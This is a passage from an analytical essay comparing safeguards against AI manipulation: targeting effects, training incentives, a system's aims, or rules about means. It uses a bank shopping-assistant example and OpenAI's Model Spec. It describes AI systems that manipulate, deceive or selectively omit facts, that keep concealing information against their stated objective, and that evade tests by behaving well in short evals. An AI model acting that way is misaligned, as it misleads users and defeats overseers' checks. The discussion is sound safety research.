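The more provocative post still scores higher than the honest one when the user's state is held fixed, because it earns 7 immediately. The safeguard removes only the gain from changing the user, so it does not stop a post from exploiting the user's current state. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the same criterion to training language models in *MONA*. They acknowledge that their method similarly cannot stop sycophancy, because a single flattering answer earns approval.

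A simpler safeguard would make the recommender consider only the immediate reward. This would also rank the honest post above the first provoking post, but it would pass over the newsletter invitation, which earns more next time because more users return rather than because their opinions have changed. A path-specific objective can still count that gain if the designer has not classed loyalty as delicate.

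The clickbait row shows a less obvious problem. Clickbait earns 7 now, but it disappoints the user, so the next post earns only 3. An ordinary two-step optimizer avoids clickbait because its total of 10 is less than the honest post's 12. Once the designer holds the user's state at its natural value, the disappointment no longer counts, and clickbait scores 13 to the honest post's 12. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reports the same reversal in a similar example. Its long-sighted optimizer serves real news until the last step, while an objective based on users' natural preferences favors clickbait throughout.

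Removing a recommender's incentive to influence users can also remove a deterrent, because the system may no longer lose reward when it loses a user's trust. The designer could leave trust out of the delicate state (the aspects of the user that the system should have no incentive to influence), so that losing it still reduces reward. But the recommender would then have an incentive to win trust by any available means.

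### Incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient

Removing a system's incentive to manipulate people can be a worthwhile precaution even if the system would never have acted on it, provided that removing it has few drawbacks. A later version of the system may also be more capable of acting on it.

Manipulation without an incentive is a harder problem for this approach. Changing the reward does not remove manipulative language that a model has already learned from its training data. A model may also continue a behavior after the reason for it is gone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model in the role of a profit-maximizer kept increasing its concealment even when this worked against its stated objective. That objective came from a prompt, not from training, so the result is only indirect evidence about training incentives.

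Manipulation can also be a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues give the case of a user who is most interested in content that would also radicalize them. A recommender with no incentive to change the user's opinions would still serve it. They therefore add a condition called stability, which requires that undirected actions be unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but withstands random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. But stability is hard to prove, and in their simulation of a recommender, users' preferences kept drifting after the incentive was removed, though more slowly.

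Carroll and colleagues (2024) respond by defining incentives more broadly. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. This definition covers side effects, but it requires the designer to predict how people would change with and without the system, which is much of the work that an effects target requires.

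An incentive can also return after the designer has removed it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click doesn't learn to drive away unpredictable users, even though losing them would improve its accuracy. But if the company trains many versions and repeatedly copies the best performers, the selection process rewards that long-term gain. In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, this kind of selection could completely change a system's behavior without any change to the reward. The bank could make the same mistake if it removed purchases from the assistant's reward but then kept whichever version sold the most. An inspection therefore has to cover how the company selects and retrains its models, as well as the reward.

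Defenders of targeting incentives can accept all this and reply that they are proposing a safeguard, not a definition of manipulation. If training incentives cause much of the manipulation that AI systems learn, as Carroll and colleagues expected in 2023, removing those incentives is worthwhile even if some manipulation has other causes. But a developer couldn't use the absence of such incentives as proof that a system is safe.

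### The mathematics tutor

Some systems, such as the math-exercise program that Carroll and colleagues describe, are useful only because they change people's minds. Like the diagram of the opinion-changing recommender, that program's diagram has a path from the exercises through the students' beliefs to the reward. If the designer cuts the path, every exercise earns the same reward, so the program can't learn which exercises to choose.

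Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, demonstrated this in a toy game. One player sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and sends a report to a second player, who bets on the number. The first player usually earns reward when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the second player. Without a safeguard, the best policy is to lie in those cases. When the researchers cut the path from the report to the bet, the lying stopped, but so did the useful reports, because no report could affect the reward. A different safeguard preserved honest reporting. It tested each new policy for deception, using a definition of intention, and rejected those that failed.

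One reply is that the designer can define the delicate state more narrowly. The tutor may change what students know about fractions, but not their anxiety or their attachment to the app. Similarly, the bank could reward its assistant when customers' estimates of repair costs become more accurate.

A diagram of an AI system's incentives can show that its reward depends on a person's belief, but not how the system changes that belief. A tutor that explains fractions and one that frightens students into memorizing the answers can have the same path from action to belief to reward. Adding a node for fear would separate them, but the designer would have to think of fear first, and targeting incentives was attractive partly because it covers tricks nobody has thought of. When a system's whole job is to change a belief, a designer can't distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by looking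 at incentives alone.

### Whose preferences should count

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a value judgment. In their simulated recommender, they treated users' preferences as delicate but not users' loyalty, because they assumed it is acceptable for a service to earn loyalty by being good. A user trying to spend less time on the service might want loyalty treated as delicate too.

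This judgment is still easier than ranking opinions. People who disagree about politics can agree that a recommender should have no incentive to change their views, and can settle this before anyone uses the system. The natural distribution is harder to agree on because it raises the counterfactual baseline problem again. If users would have become more polarized anyway, a path-specific objective rewards the recommender for pleasing those polarized users.

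A 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues models people whose reward functions, meaning the value they place on each outcome, can change over time and under the system's influence. In one example, Bob values each round of his ordinary feed at 10 and a round of conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing the conspiracy theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values them at 100 and the ordinary feed at −100. Over three rounds, converting him yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone yields 30. A system that maximizes his total satisfaction, scoring each round by the values he holds at the time, will convert him.

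Judging everything by Bob's original preferences prevents this. But the same numbers describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would protect Bob's original preferences but favor Diana's later ones. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no objective based on these numbers alone can treat them differently.

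Judging outcomes by the preferences people would have without the system's influence doesn't always protect them either. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it and would hate the life. He would keep the ambition if left alone, so an objective based on the preferences he would have then favors pushing him into poetry. The system has no incentive to change his preferences, but pushing him into poetry changes them anyway and makes him unhappy.

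Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either favors some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective requires the system's actions to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. For both Bob and Diana, doing nothing is the only option that meets this requirement.

Safeguards that target effects face the same problem whenever an AI's influence changes the standard people use to judge that influence. The problem is fairly small for the bank's assistant, because most customers who learn about repair costs still want a good machine at a fair price. It is much larger for a companion chatbot that someone talks to every day for years, since there may be no way to say what that person would have wanted without it.

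## The case for targeting the system's aims

An incentive analysis cannot distinguish a tutor that explains fractions from one that frightens students into memorizing the answers. An aim, or intent, is an outcome that a system chooses its action to bring about. A safeguard that targets aims is meant to distinguish the two tutors by identifying which consequences explain each one's choice of words.

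Suppose the bank forbids its assistant to mention expiring offers. If the assistant was only copying such remarks from sales websites, the ban may end the problem. But if it chooses remarks because they lead to sales, it will probably switch to another tactic, such as warning that only two machines are left or telling a story about a flooded kitchen. These tactics have little in common except that they lead to sales. A tester who knows the assistant is aiming for sales can expect a new tactic before seeing it.

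Aims also help predict behavior in situations that nobody has tested. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses AI agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent, trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, kept running to the end of the level when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Another, trained with coins in many places, collected them wherever they were. Both had an incentive to get coins and would have behaved much the same on levels with the coin at the far right, but only the second was aiming for the coin.

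A system can aim to manipulate someone and fail. If a customer ignores a false deadline, a measure of effects misses the attempt. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, notes that under criminal law, someone who plants a bomb that turns out to be a dud still intended the explosion. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, have a language model talk to a simulated user about topics such as conspiracy theories, and score whether the model tries to persuade rather than whether it succeeds.

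### A single bad message

Even a strict definition of manipulation can count accidents as manipulation if it leaves out intent. Carroll and colleagues (2023) consider a definition that requires manipulation to be covert, harmful and rewarded in training. A single message from a system that is still trying things at random might meet all three conditions, even though the system has no settled tendency to send such messages. Ashton similarly doubts that a system that is exploring intends the results of its actions, since it acts to discover what they are.

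This is a good reason not to call the system a manipulator, but a weaker reason to ignore the message. If the message earned reward, training will make similar messages more likely, so a developer would want to catch it the first time. A definition of manipulation can also exclude accidents without requiring intent. The one Pepp and her co-authors propose would exclude this accident because the message's tendency to bypass reasoning doesn't explain why the system sent it.

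### If the outcome were already guaranteed

To decide whether an agent intended an outcome, Ward and colleagues start by asking whether another action would have been just as good for the agent if it too were guaranteed to produce that outcome. If so, the agent intended the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys a neighbor's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended the payment. The loss of the car was a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

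Suppose the bank's assistant tells a hesitant customer that there are "only two left" of a washing machine. A tester can check whether it would say the same to someone who had already paid. If it would, perhaps because it copies the stock count into every reply, the remark may have nothing to do with the sale. If it wouldn't, the sale was probably part of the reason for the remark. The tester can then check whether the assistant also says this to customers who already think the machine is selling out. If it doesn't, it was aiming at that belief as a means to the sale.

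A means chosen to reach a goal counts as intended, even if it is not itself a goal. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his further purpose. By the same reasoning, the bank could not excuse a false belief about stock by saying that the assistant's only aim was the sale.

### Three formal definitions

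Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, state the test in terms of expected utility. Let a be the action, O one or more outcomes, and O_a the value O would take if the agent did a. The agent intends to affect O if, for some alternative action a′,

E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, with O fixed at O_a)],

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies this condition. In words, once O is settled, the agent has no further reason to prefer a.

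Suppose a sale is worth 10 to the assistant, and the remark about stock raises the chance of a sale from 30% to 50% but lowers customer ratings by an amount worth 0.5. The remark is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and silence is worth 3, so the assistant makes the remark. If sales were guaranteed to turn out as they would with the remark, even if the assistant stayed silent, silence would be worth 5. The assistant would then do better to keep quiet, so it intends the remark to affect the sale.

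The condition about smaller sets matters when a system has several reasons for an action. Suppose customers like hearing about stock, so that the remark adds 0.5 to ratings instead. The remark is now worth 5.5, while silence with sales guaranteed is still worth 5. The assistant would make the remark even to someone who had already paid, so a tester who fixed only the sale would wrongly conclude that the assistant didn't intend it. With both sales and ratings fixed, silence is worth 5.5 too. Fixing either one alone doesn't make silence as good as the remark, so the assistant intends both. A side effect such as the customer's anxiety doesn't count as intended, because fixing it as well makes no difference.

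The result depends on which alternatives the tester allows. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. If the bank compared the remark about stock with an equally effective sales pitch, it would likewise find no intent to sell. A plain list of prices and features seems a fairer comparison, but someone has to choose it.

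Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intending a particular outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome only if it is the best result, by the agent's own utility, that the agent thinks its action might have. Ward and colleagues found a problem with this by imagining a recommender that earns reward when people watch its videos, some of whom fall asleep with the app running. If sleeping users bring the highest reward, the definition implies that the only viewing the recommender intends is by users who fall asleep, even though it cannot influence whether they do. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the guarantee separately to each set of circumstances. On their definition, the recommender intends the viewing it causes but not the viewing that would have happened anyway. The bank's assistant would likewise intend the purchases its remark brought about, but not purchases by customers who would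 have bought anyway.

Intent provably requires a path from the decision through the outcome to utility, as an instrumental control incentive does. Unlike that incentive, intent depends on the agent's actual reasons and its own picture of the world.

Ashton draws his definition of direct intent from criminal law and does not use the guaranteed-outcome test. The definition has four conditions: the system could have acted otherwise, it can observe or infer the result, it foresees that its action can cause the result, and it aims at the result. The aim can be implicit, which requires only that the system had another option it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Ashton argues that courts already reason this way. If someone knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head, a court will not require further proof of purpose.

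This makes Ashton's definition easier to apply but much broader. The assistant meets the condition for an implicit aim if it foresees that talk of scarcity will make customers anxious and could have said something calmer. Under the other two definitions, the anxiety would be a side effect.

### Which aims are bad

An honest teacher also counts as intending to change beliefs under the "already guaranteed" test, because the teacher skips the lesson on fractions for a student who already understands them. An honest shopping assistant would likewise stop mentioning stock after the purchase, because the customer no longer needs to know. A usable rule therefore has to name an aim that is bad in itself.

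One aim that a safeguard could target is causing a belief that the system takes to be false. Sahbane and colleagues define deception in roughly this way: one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the claim, and the deceiver does not itself believe the claim. Under this definition, the falsehood doesn't have to be part of the deceiver's goal. An assistant that invents a shortage to persuade a customer would do just as well if the shortage were real, so a rule that required it to want the customer to be wrong would not cover it.

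If there really are only two machines left, the remark is not deceptive, but the assistant may still be using it to stop the customer from thinking. Preventing reflection is therefore a second candidate. It is harder to test for, since a helpful assistant would also warn a slow customer that stock was running out. The bank could test for it by letting customers reserve a machine for a week for free. An assistant trying to protect the customer from missing out would mention the reservation, while one trying to prevent her from comparing prices would have reason not to.

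### Changing what works

A tester can look for a system's aims without access to its beliefs or values, by changing how its actions affect people and checking whether it adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes this kind of adaptation as a test of whether a system is trying to influence something. It defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm would change its prices if customers responded to them differently, but a rock that happens to block a pipe would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

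For the bank, the tester could build simulated customers who ignore talk of scarcity but buy when flattered. An assistant that keeps announcing low stock is probably following a habit. If it learns what works and switches to flattery, Carroll and colleagues would take the switch as a sign of planning, because it preserves the assistant's influence. The tester should also vary the number of machines actually in the warehouse, because an honest assistant's remarks about stock will change with that number, while a manipulative one's will depend on the customer's hesitation.

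Ward and colleagues' version of the test worked as it should when they instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to make a user say "banana". The model hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word, then stopped, but it kept hinting when the user said "apple".

The test gave a misleading result on a request to translate French instructions for making C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the researchers added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence either made GPT-4 recognize what the text was about or shifted its balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed may affect its behavior in other ways too, so a tester needs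 to try many variants of the prompt before drawing a conclusion.

A negative result can also mislead. Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained system with fixed parameters may be unable to adapt, even though its training would have produced different behavior in a different world. In that case, they would count the system and its training process together as the agent. The assistant might therefore pass the test in conversation, yet learn to flatter if the bank retrained it on customers who respond to flattery.

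### How far language models have aims

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral test agrees with their main definition if the system always does what is best for its goal, however the world changes, and changes its behavior only when doing so serves that goal better. They argue that GPT-4 came close to meeting this assumption. The assumption is doubtful for many models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers do not fully use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given.

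Models can also be drawn to things that don't help them reach a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had a language model navigate a grid to a target square. They placed a key on the grid but removed the door it opened. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. An observer could easily conclude that collecting keys was one of its aims.

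*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models in 11 simulated situations where a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message. The study varied six strategic features, including whether the misbehavior would achieve anything, and six others, including explicit instructions and irrelevant text. The two groups of features explained the models' behavior about equally well. The situations did not involve persuasion, but the result suggests that aims help predict a model's behavior while being far from fully explaining it.

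### Objections to an intent test

The formal definitions refer to what a system expects and values, and developers don't write either into a language model. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, show that a tester can infer some of this from a model's choices. They asked one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be more severe. A single scale of importance matched the direction of 99% of the goal comparisons, and a single scale of severity matched 98% of the harm comparisons. Together, the two scales explained over half the variation in how the model resolved conflicts the researchers had held back. The questions were short and allowed only two answers, and the model was more inclined to refuse when the same conflicts were placed in a story.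 Written reasoning and probes of internal activity may provide further evidence, though both have problems.

Carroll and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty. A system may represent people in concepts unlike ours, so its planning might not look like planning to change anyone's mind, even if that is the result. The bank's assistant might represent only patterns of conversation that end in purchases, and nothing corresponding to a belief about stock. A behavioral test partly avoids this problem, because the tester can hold the customer's belief fixed and watch how the assistant responds without knowing how it represents that belief.

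But the tester's own concepts then affect the verdict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a runaway trolley that someone diverts so that it hits one person and stops before reaching five others. The person who diverts it intends the hit but not the death if the model treats being hit and dying as separate variables, and intends the death if the model treats them as one. A tester who models the assistant has to make similar choices, such as whether to treat hurrying a customer and preventing her from comparing prices as one variable.

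A developer might also try to avoid liability under an intent rule by arguing that nobody has shown what its system was aiming at. Ashton thinks a clear definition of intent would make this harder, because an owner could less easily claim not to have known what the algorithm intended, and courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The law still has a gap, because a person can be liable for assisting a crime only if someone commits one, and software cannot commit crimes. Regulators could stop developers from using a lack of proof as a defence by treating a proven bad aim as sufficient for action but not necessary.

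That leaves careless harm, such as when an assistant sells costly funds with no regard for customers' losses. It does not intend the losses, because it would sell the funds whether or not anyone lost money. Ashton expects algorithms to cause more harm through such side effects than on purpose. He proposes borrowing the legal idea of oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent knows are almost certain if its plan succeeds. The standard example is someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money without caring about the passengers. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds this idea to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent. Oblique intent can also be easier to prove, because a court needs to know only that the agent had some aim, not what it was.

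If a remark seriously misleads one customer in 200, harm in any single conversation is too unlikely to meet the near-certainty condition, so the assistant does not obliquely intend it. Over 1,000 independent conversations, the chance that the remark misleads at least one customer is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. The rule would therefore cover the harm if it were applied to the assistant's general policy instead of each conversation, provided the assistant foresees the harm. A recklessness standard would cover less certain harms, but someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable and how serious each loss is. The bank would then need much of the same evidence about customers that an effects target requires.

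## The case for rules about means: forbidden tactics and permitted methods

When the bank's assistant drafts a reply, it has the conversation, the product data and its instructions. It can check whether the offer it plans to mention really ends tonight. It has no data on whether the customer will regret the purchase in a year or on which of its habits training rewarded, and it may not be able to report its own aims accurately. Developers who control a model through written instructions therefore often choose the fourth target, means, and write rules about the conduct itself.

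OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a similar reason for the detailed rules in the company's Model Spec. A model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, which rarely shows the user's full situation or what will happen to the answer afterwards. Specific rules settle many judgment calls in advance, which makes the model's behavior easier to predict. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the rules before it answers, but warns that this is not a complete solution.

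A rule about means also handles a case that is awkward for safeguards that target effects, where the assistant gives a customer a false deadline that happens to correct the customer's estimate. The assistant has broken the rule because the deadline is false, and nobody has to work out whether the customer ended up better off. A customer who kept the transcript could prove the breach without seeing the bank's sales figures or training records.

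### A list of tactics or a list of methods

A rule about means can either forbid specific tactics, such as false urgency, guilt, concealment and selective omission, or permit only specific methods of changing someone's mind, such as accurate evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that fit the facts.

Suppose a customer who lives on the third floor is buying a washing machine and hesitates over a €20 safety hose that shuts off the water if it bursts. The table applies both rules to three possible replies from the assistant.

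| Reply | List of forbidden tactics | Rule naming permitted means |
|---|---|---|
| "The discount ends tonight." (It has no end date.) | Forbidden as false urgency | Forbidden as inaccurate |
| "I can tell you're a careful person, and this is the careful choice." | Allowed, because flattery is not on the list | Forbidden, because it is no evidence about the hose |
| "If an ordinary hose bursts, the water will go through your neighbor's ceiling." | Possibly forbidden as guilt | Allowed if the risk is big enough to justify the worry |

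The first reply is easy to grade under either rule, because anyone with the bank's list of offers can see that the discount has no end date. Two graders would rarely disagree.

The list misses the flattery in the second reply, which is the kind of failure critics of such lists expect. The bank can add flattery to the list once someone notices it, but by then many customers have heard it. The rule about permitted means forbids the flattery even if nobody anticipated it, because the remark gives the customer no reason to want the hose.

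The third reply shows a drawback of this wider coverage. Suppose a burst hose does €5,000 of damage on average. If one ordinary hose in 100 bursts during the life of a machine, the expected loss is €50, and the neighbor's ceiling is worth mentioning. If one in 10,000 bursts, the expected loss is 50 cents, and the same sentence is scaremongering. A grader who has only the transcript can't tell which rate is right. The list can also lead to the wrong judgment here, since "guilt" could cover any mention of other people's interests, and a strict grader would delete a useful warning.

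Developers sometimes remove individual tactics after release. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI did not call these phrases manipulative, but they resemble the tricks websites use to keep people reading. Such phrases are easy to find in a transcript, but removing them doesn't show why the model used them or whether it will prolong conversations in other ways.

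A rule that permits only evidence and argument can also forbid too much. It would forbid "Congratulations on the new apartment," which nobody wants to ban. The bank could limit the rule to remarks that are meant to affect a decision, or that do affect one, but then it would still need evidence about aims or effects. The rule also doesn't settle the order in which the assistant lists products, so the bank needs a convention for that, such as sorting by price unless the customer asks for something else.

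I expect most developers to need both a short list of tactics that are nearly always wrong and a general standard for everything else. OpenAI compares its own mix of the two to a written constitution and case law. A constitution can't anticipate every case, so people also need explicit rulings on the difficult ones. The company argues that a more capable model will still need written rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the public would have nothing specific to dispute.

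### What OpenAI's Model Spec targets

OpenAI has changed its approach to influence since it published the first Model Spec in 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among that version's default behaviors. Read literally, this rule would stop the bank's assistant from telling a customer that she overestimates the risk of a breakdown, and it would prevent a model from tutoring mathematics. By February 2025, OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* described the principle as "avoiding steering users with an agenda". A model can follow that principle and still correct a mistake, but checking whether it has an agenda requires checking its aims, which is harder than checking its words.

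The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published on October 29, 2026, has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The same argument favors naming permitted means over listing forbidden tactics. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

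The change may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He still reads the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, unlike Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue.

One passage that Mowshowitz quotes comes close to a rule about permitted means. It concerns people who may want something now that they would reject on reflection, such as a user about to send an angry email. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help the user think. It must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. In the bank's case, the assistant could tell a customer how a fund's fees add up over 20 years, but it could not quietly leave the fund off the list because it expected her to regret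 buying it.

Other parts of the Spec target effects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, an effect similar to the damage to reasoning that a tester could measure after a conversation.

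Two sections that OpenAI added in 2025 introduce other kinds of rule. "No other objectives", from September 2025, commits the company to optimizing its models' responses for benefit to users, and not for revenue or time on the site that does users no good. These commitments concern incentives, but the title, read as an instruction to the model, is a rule about aims. "Respect real-world ties", from October 2025, discourages language or behavior that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. It protects an outcome, although a model can follow it only by controlling what it says.

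| Part of the Spec | Who has to comply | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about what the model knows and does | The model | Means |
| Attention to foreseeable consequences | The model | Effects |
| "Respect real-world ties" | The model | Effects, through rules on language and behavior |
| "No other objectives" | Largely the company | Incentives and aims |
| No use of hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose | The company | The company's own intent |

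The mixture is reasonable because the targets cover different failures. A companion chatbot could leave someone isolated without ever lying, and preventing isolation wouldn't stop a chatbot from lying about a warranty. But Mowshowitz points out that the values can also conflict. An assistant might keep a customer from putting her savings into a ruinous fund by exaggerating the fund's losses, which honesty forbids. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases like this one.

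### Promises that only the company can keep

In its March 2026 account, OpenAI distinguishes instructions to the model from commitments by the company. The Spec's opening statement of goals is not a direct instruction, because benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal and the company does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. OpenAI says that "No other objectives" and the "red-line principles", a set of commitments near the start of the Spec, contain promises about its training intentions and how it deploys its models. For example, OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages, the instructions it adds to a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity.

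Transcripts can't prove that OpenAI keeps such promises, because a model's behavior doesn't prove what its training rewarded. Checking the promise about revenue requires access to the company's reward data and its criteria for selecting models.

The promise about ChatGPT also doesn't cover products that other businesses, such as the bank, might build on OpenAI's models. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority, from root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, down through system, developer and user instructions to guidelines. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which developers and users can override with explicit instructions. The bank could therefore tell its assistant to favor the bank's own funds. Customers may not know, because they usually see only the conversation. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require outside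 developers to follow the principles it sets for its own products, though its usage policies still apply.

"Respect real-world ties", by contrast, was a root rule when OpenAI introduced it. The October 2025 Spec therefore protected people more firmly from emotional reliance than from a one-sided list of funds. There is a case for this ranking, since a shop's assistant must be able to promote the shop's products and most customers expect it to. A red line covering all deployments does rule out using the models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines are unchanged in the new version. But the red line names manipulation in general, not particular tactics, so someone has to decide when favoring the bank's funds becomes manipulation.

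### Grading a model against the rules

A rule about means is useful in training and testing only if someone can grade replies against it with little effort. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for the whole Spec. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. Each prompt is a short conversation with a rubric that explains what compliance means in that case. In one example, a developer has told a bot to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so the only compliant answer is one haiku.

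The model under test writes a reply. A second model, GPT-5 Thinking, then reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the median is the final score. A final score of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. To check the rubrics, the researchers wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and looked for cases where the grader's scores didn't match the labels.

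GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, o3 on 80% and GPT-5 Instant on 82%. GPT-5 Thinking did best, with 89%, ahead of the later GPT-5.4 Thinking (87%) and GPT-5.3 Instant (84%). Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the improvement to changes in the Spec, because OpenAI trained the older models before writing some of the current rules. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often the situations they describe arise. The scores predate the October 2026 version of the Spec.

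These figures cover everything from instruction-following to the quality of the work, so they are weak evidence about manipulation in particular. The test has fewer than three prompts per clause on average. Even with three, a model that breaks a rule in one conversation out of ten would have about a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing them all. The prompts also describe simple, everyday situations. Guo and Wolfe have yet to add longer conversations and users who try to trick the model, so a model that starts to flatter a customer only after 20 messages would probably score well.

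A dedicated test could contain a much higher share of relevant conversations. The bank could write 500 in which a customer hesitates, vary the product and the customer's mood, and count how often the assistant uses invented deadlines, guilt or flattery. It could also give the grader the real stock levels and repair records, so the grader could tell true warnings from false ones. Such a test would measure how often the assistant breaks the rules, not how many customers it misleads.

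Passing it would not show why the assistant behaves well either. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

### True statements that mislead

A more basic objection is that an assistant can mislead someone without saying anything false or reasoning badly. Suppose the bank has repair reports from ten owners of the same model of washing machine, and two of the machines needed a major repair within five years. A customer with no idea of the risk asks about a warranty. The assistant truthfully describes three of the ten machines, including the two that needed a major repair.

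If the customer assumes that the three are typical, she can reason perfectly well and still get the wrong answer. Say she starts out treating every breakdown rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After hearing of k breakdowns among n machines, her estimate should be

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

After hearing about three machines, two of which broke down, she estimates the chance of a breakdown at 3/5, or 0.6. If she had heard about all ten machines, two of which broke down, her estimate would have been 3/12, or 0.25. If the warranty costs €100 and covers a €200 repair, it is worth €120 to her at the first estimate and €50 at the second, so she buys it when she would otherwise have declined.

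A ban on selective omission covers this case in principle, but every reply leaves something out, so the bank needs a way to tell which omissions matter. It could require the assistant to include any fact that would change the customer's decision, which would include the facts about the other seven machines. But this rule, like a test based on decisions, would allow an omission that distorted her estimate without changing what she bought. A stricter rule would require any fact that would substantially change her estimate. Both rules depend on what the customer would think if she knew more, so they partly target effects. They are still easier to apply than measuring real effects, because a grader with the repair records can judge a reply without following any customers.

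The bank could also take the selection out of the assistant's hands by requiring it to give the result for all the reports, or for the latest ten, no matter which product it is discussing. A grader could easily check this, and the same approach would stop the assistant from quoting only a fund's best year. The approach works where a complete record exists. But when a customer asks whether to spend her savings on a house or keep them invested, there is no full list of considerations to report, and the answer depends largely on which ones the assistant chooses to mention. The assistant could give the best case for each side and explain how it chose its points, but a grader would still have to judge whether the result was balanced. That judgment becomes harder as systems get better at finding true statements that favor one side.

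Comparing conversations can show whether the assistant's choice of facts depends on what it is selling. It might mention the eight machines that didn't break down when selling the washing machine, and the two that did when selling the warranty. Either reply might look acceptable by itself. A tester can detect the pattern by asking about the same repair records on behalf of customers considering different purchases. The assistant can't detect it by checking a single draft, because it doesn't see the other conversations.

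## Can harmful effects be measured in trials with human participants?

By comparing an assistant's replies, a tester can show that it selects facts to help make a sale, but not how many customers buy the wrong washing machine. Measuring that requires an experiment in which some people talk to the assistant and similar people don't. Automated tests are a poor substitute because, as Gausen (2025) points out in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, they can detect a persuasive argument in a model's reply, but the argument's effect depends on who reads it and what they already thought.

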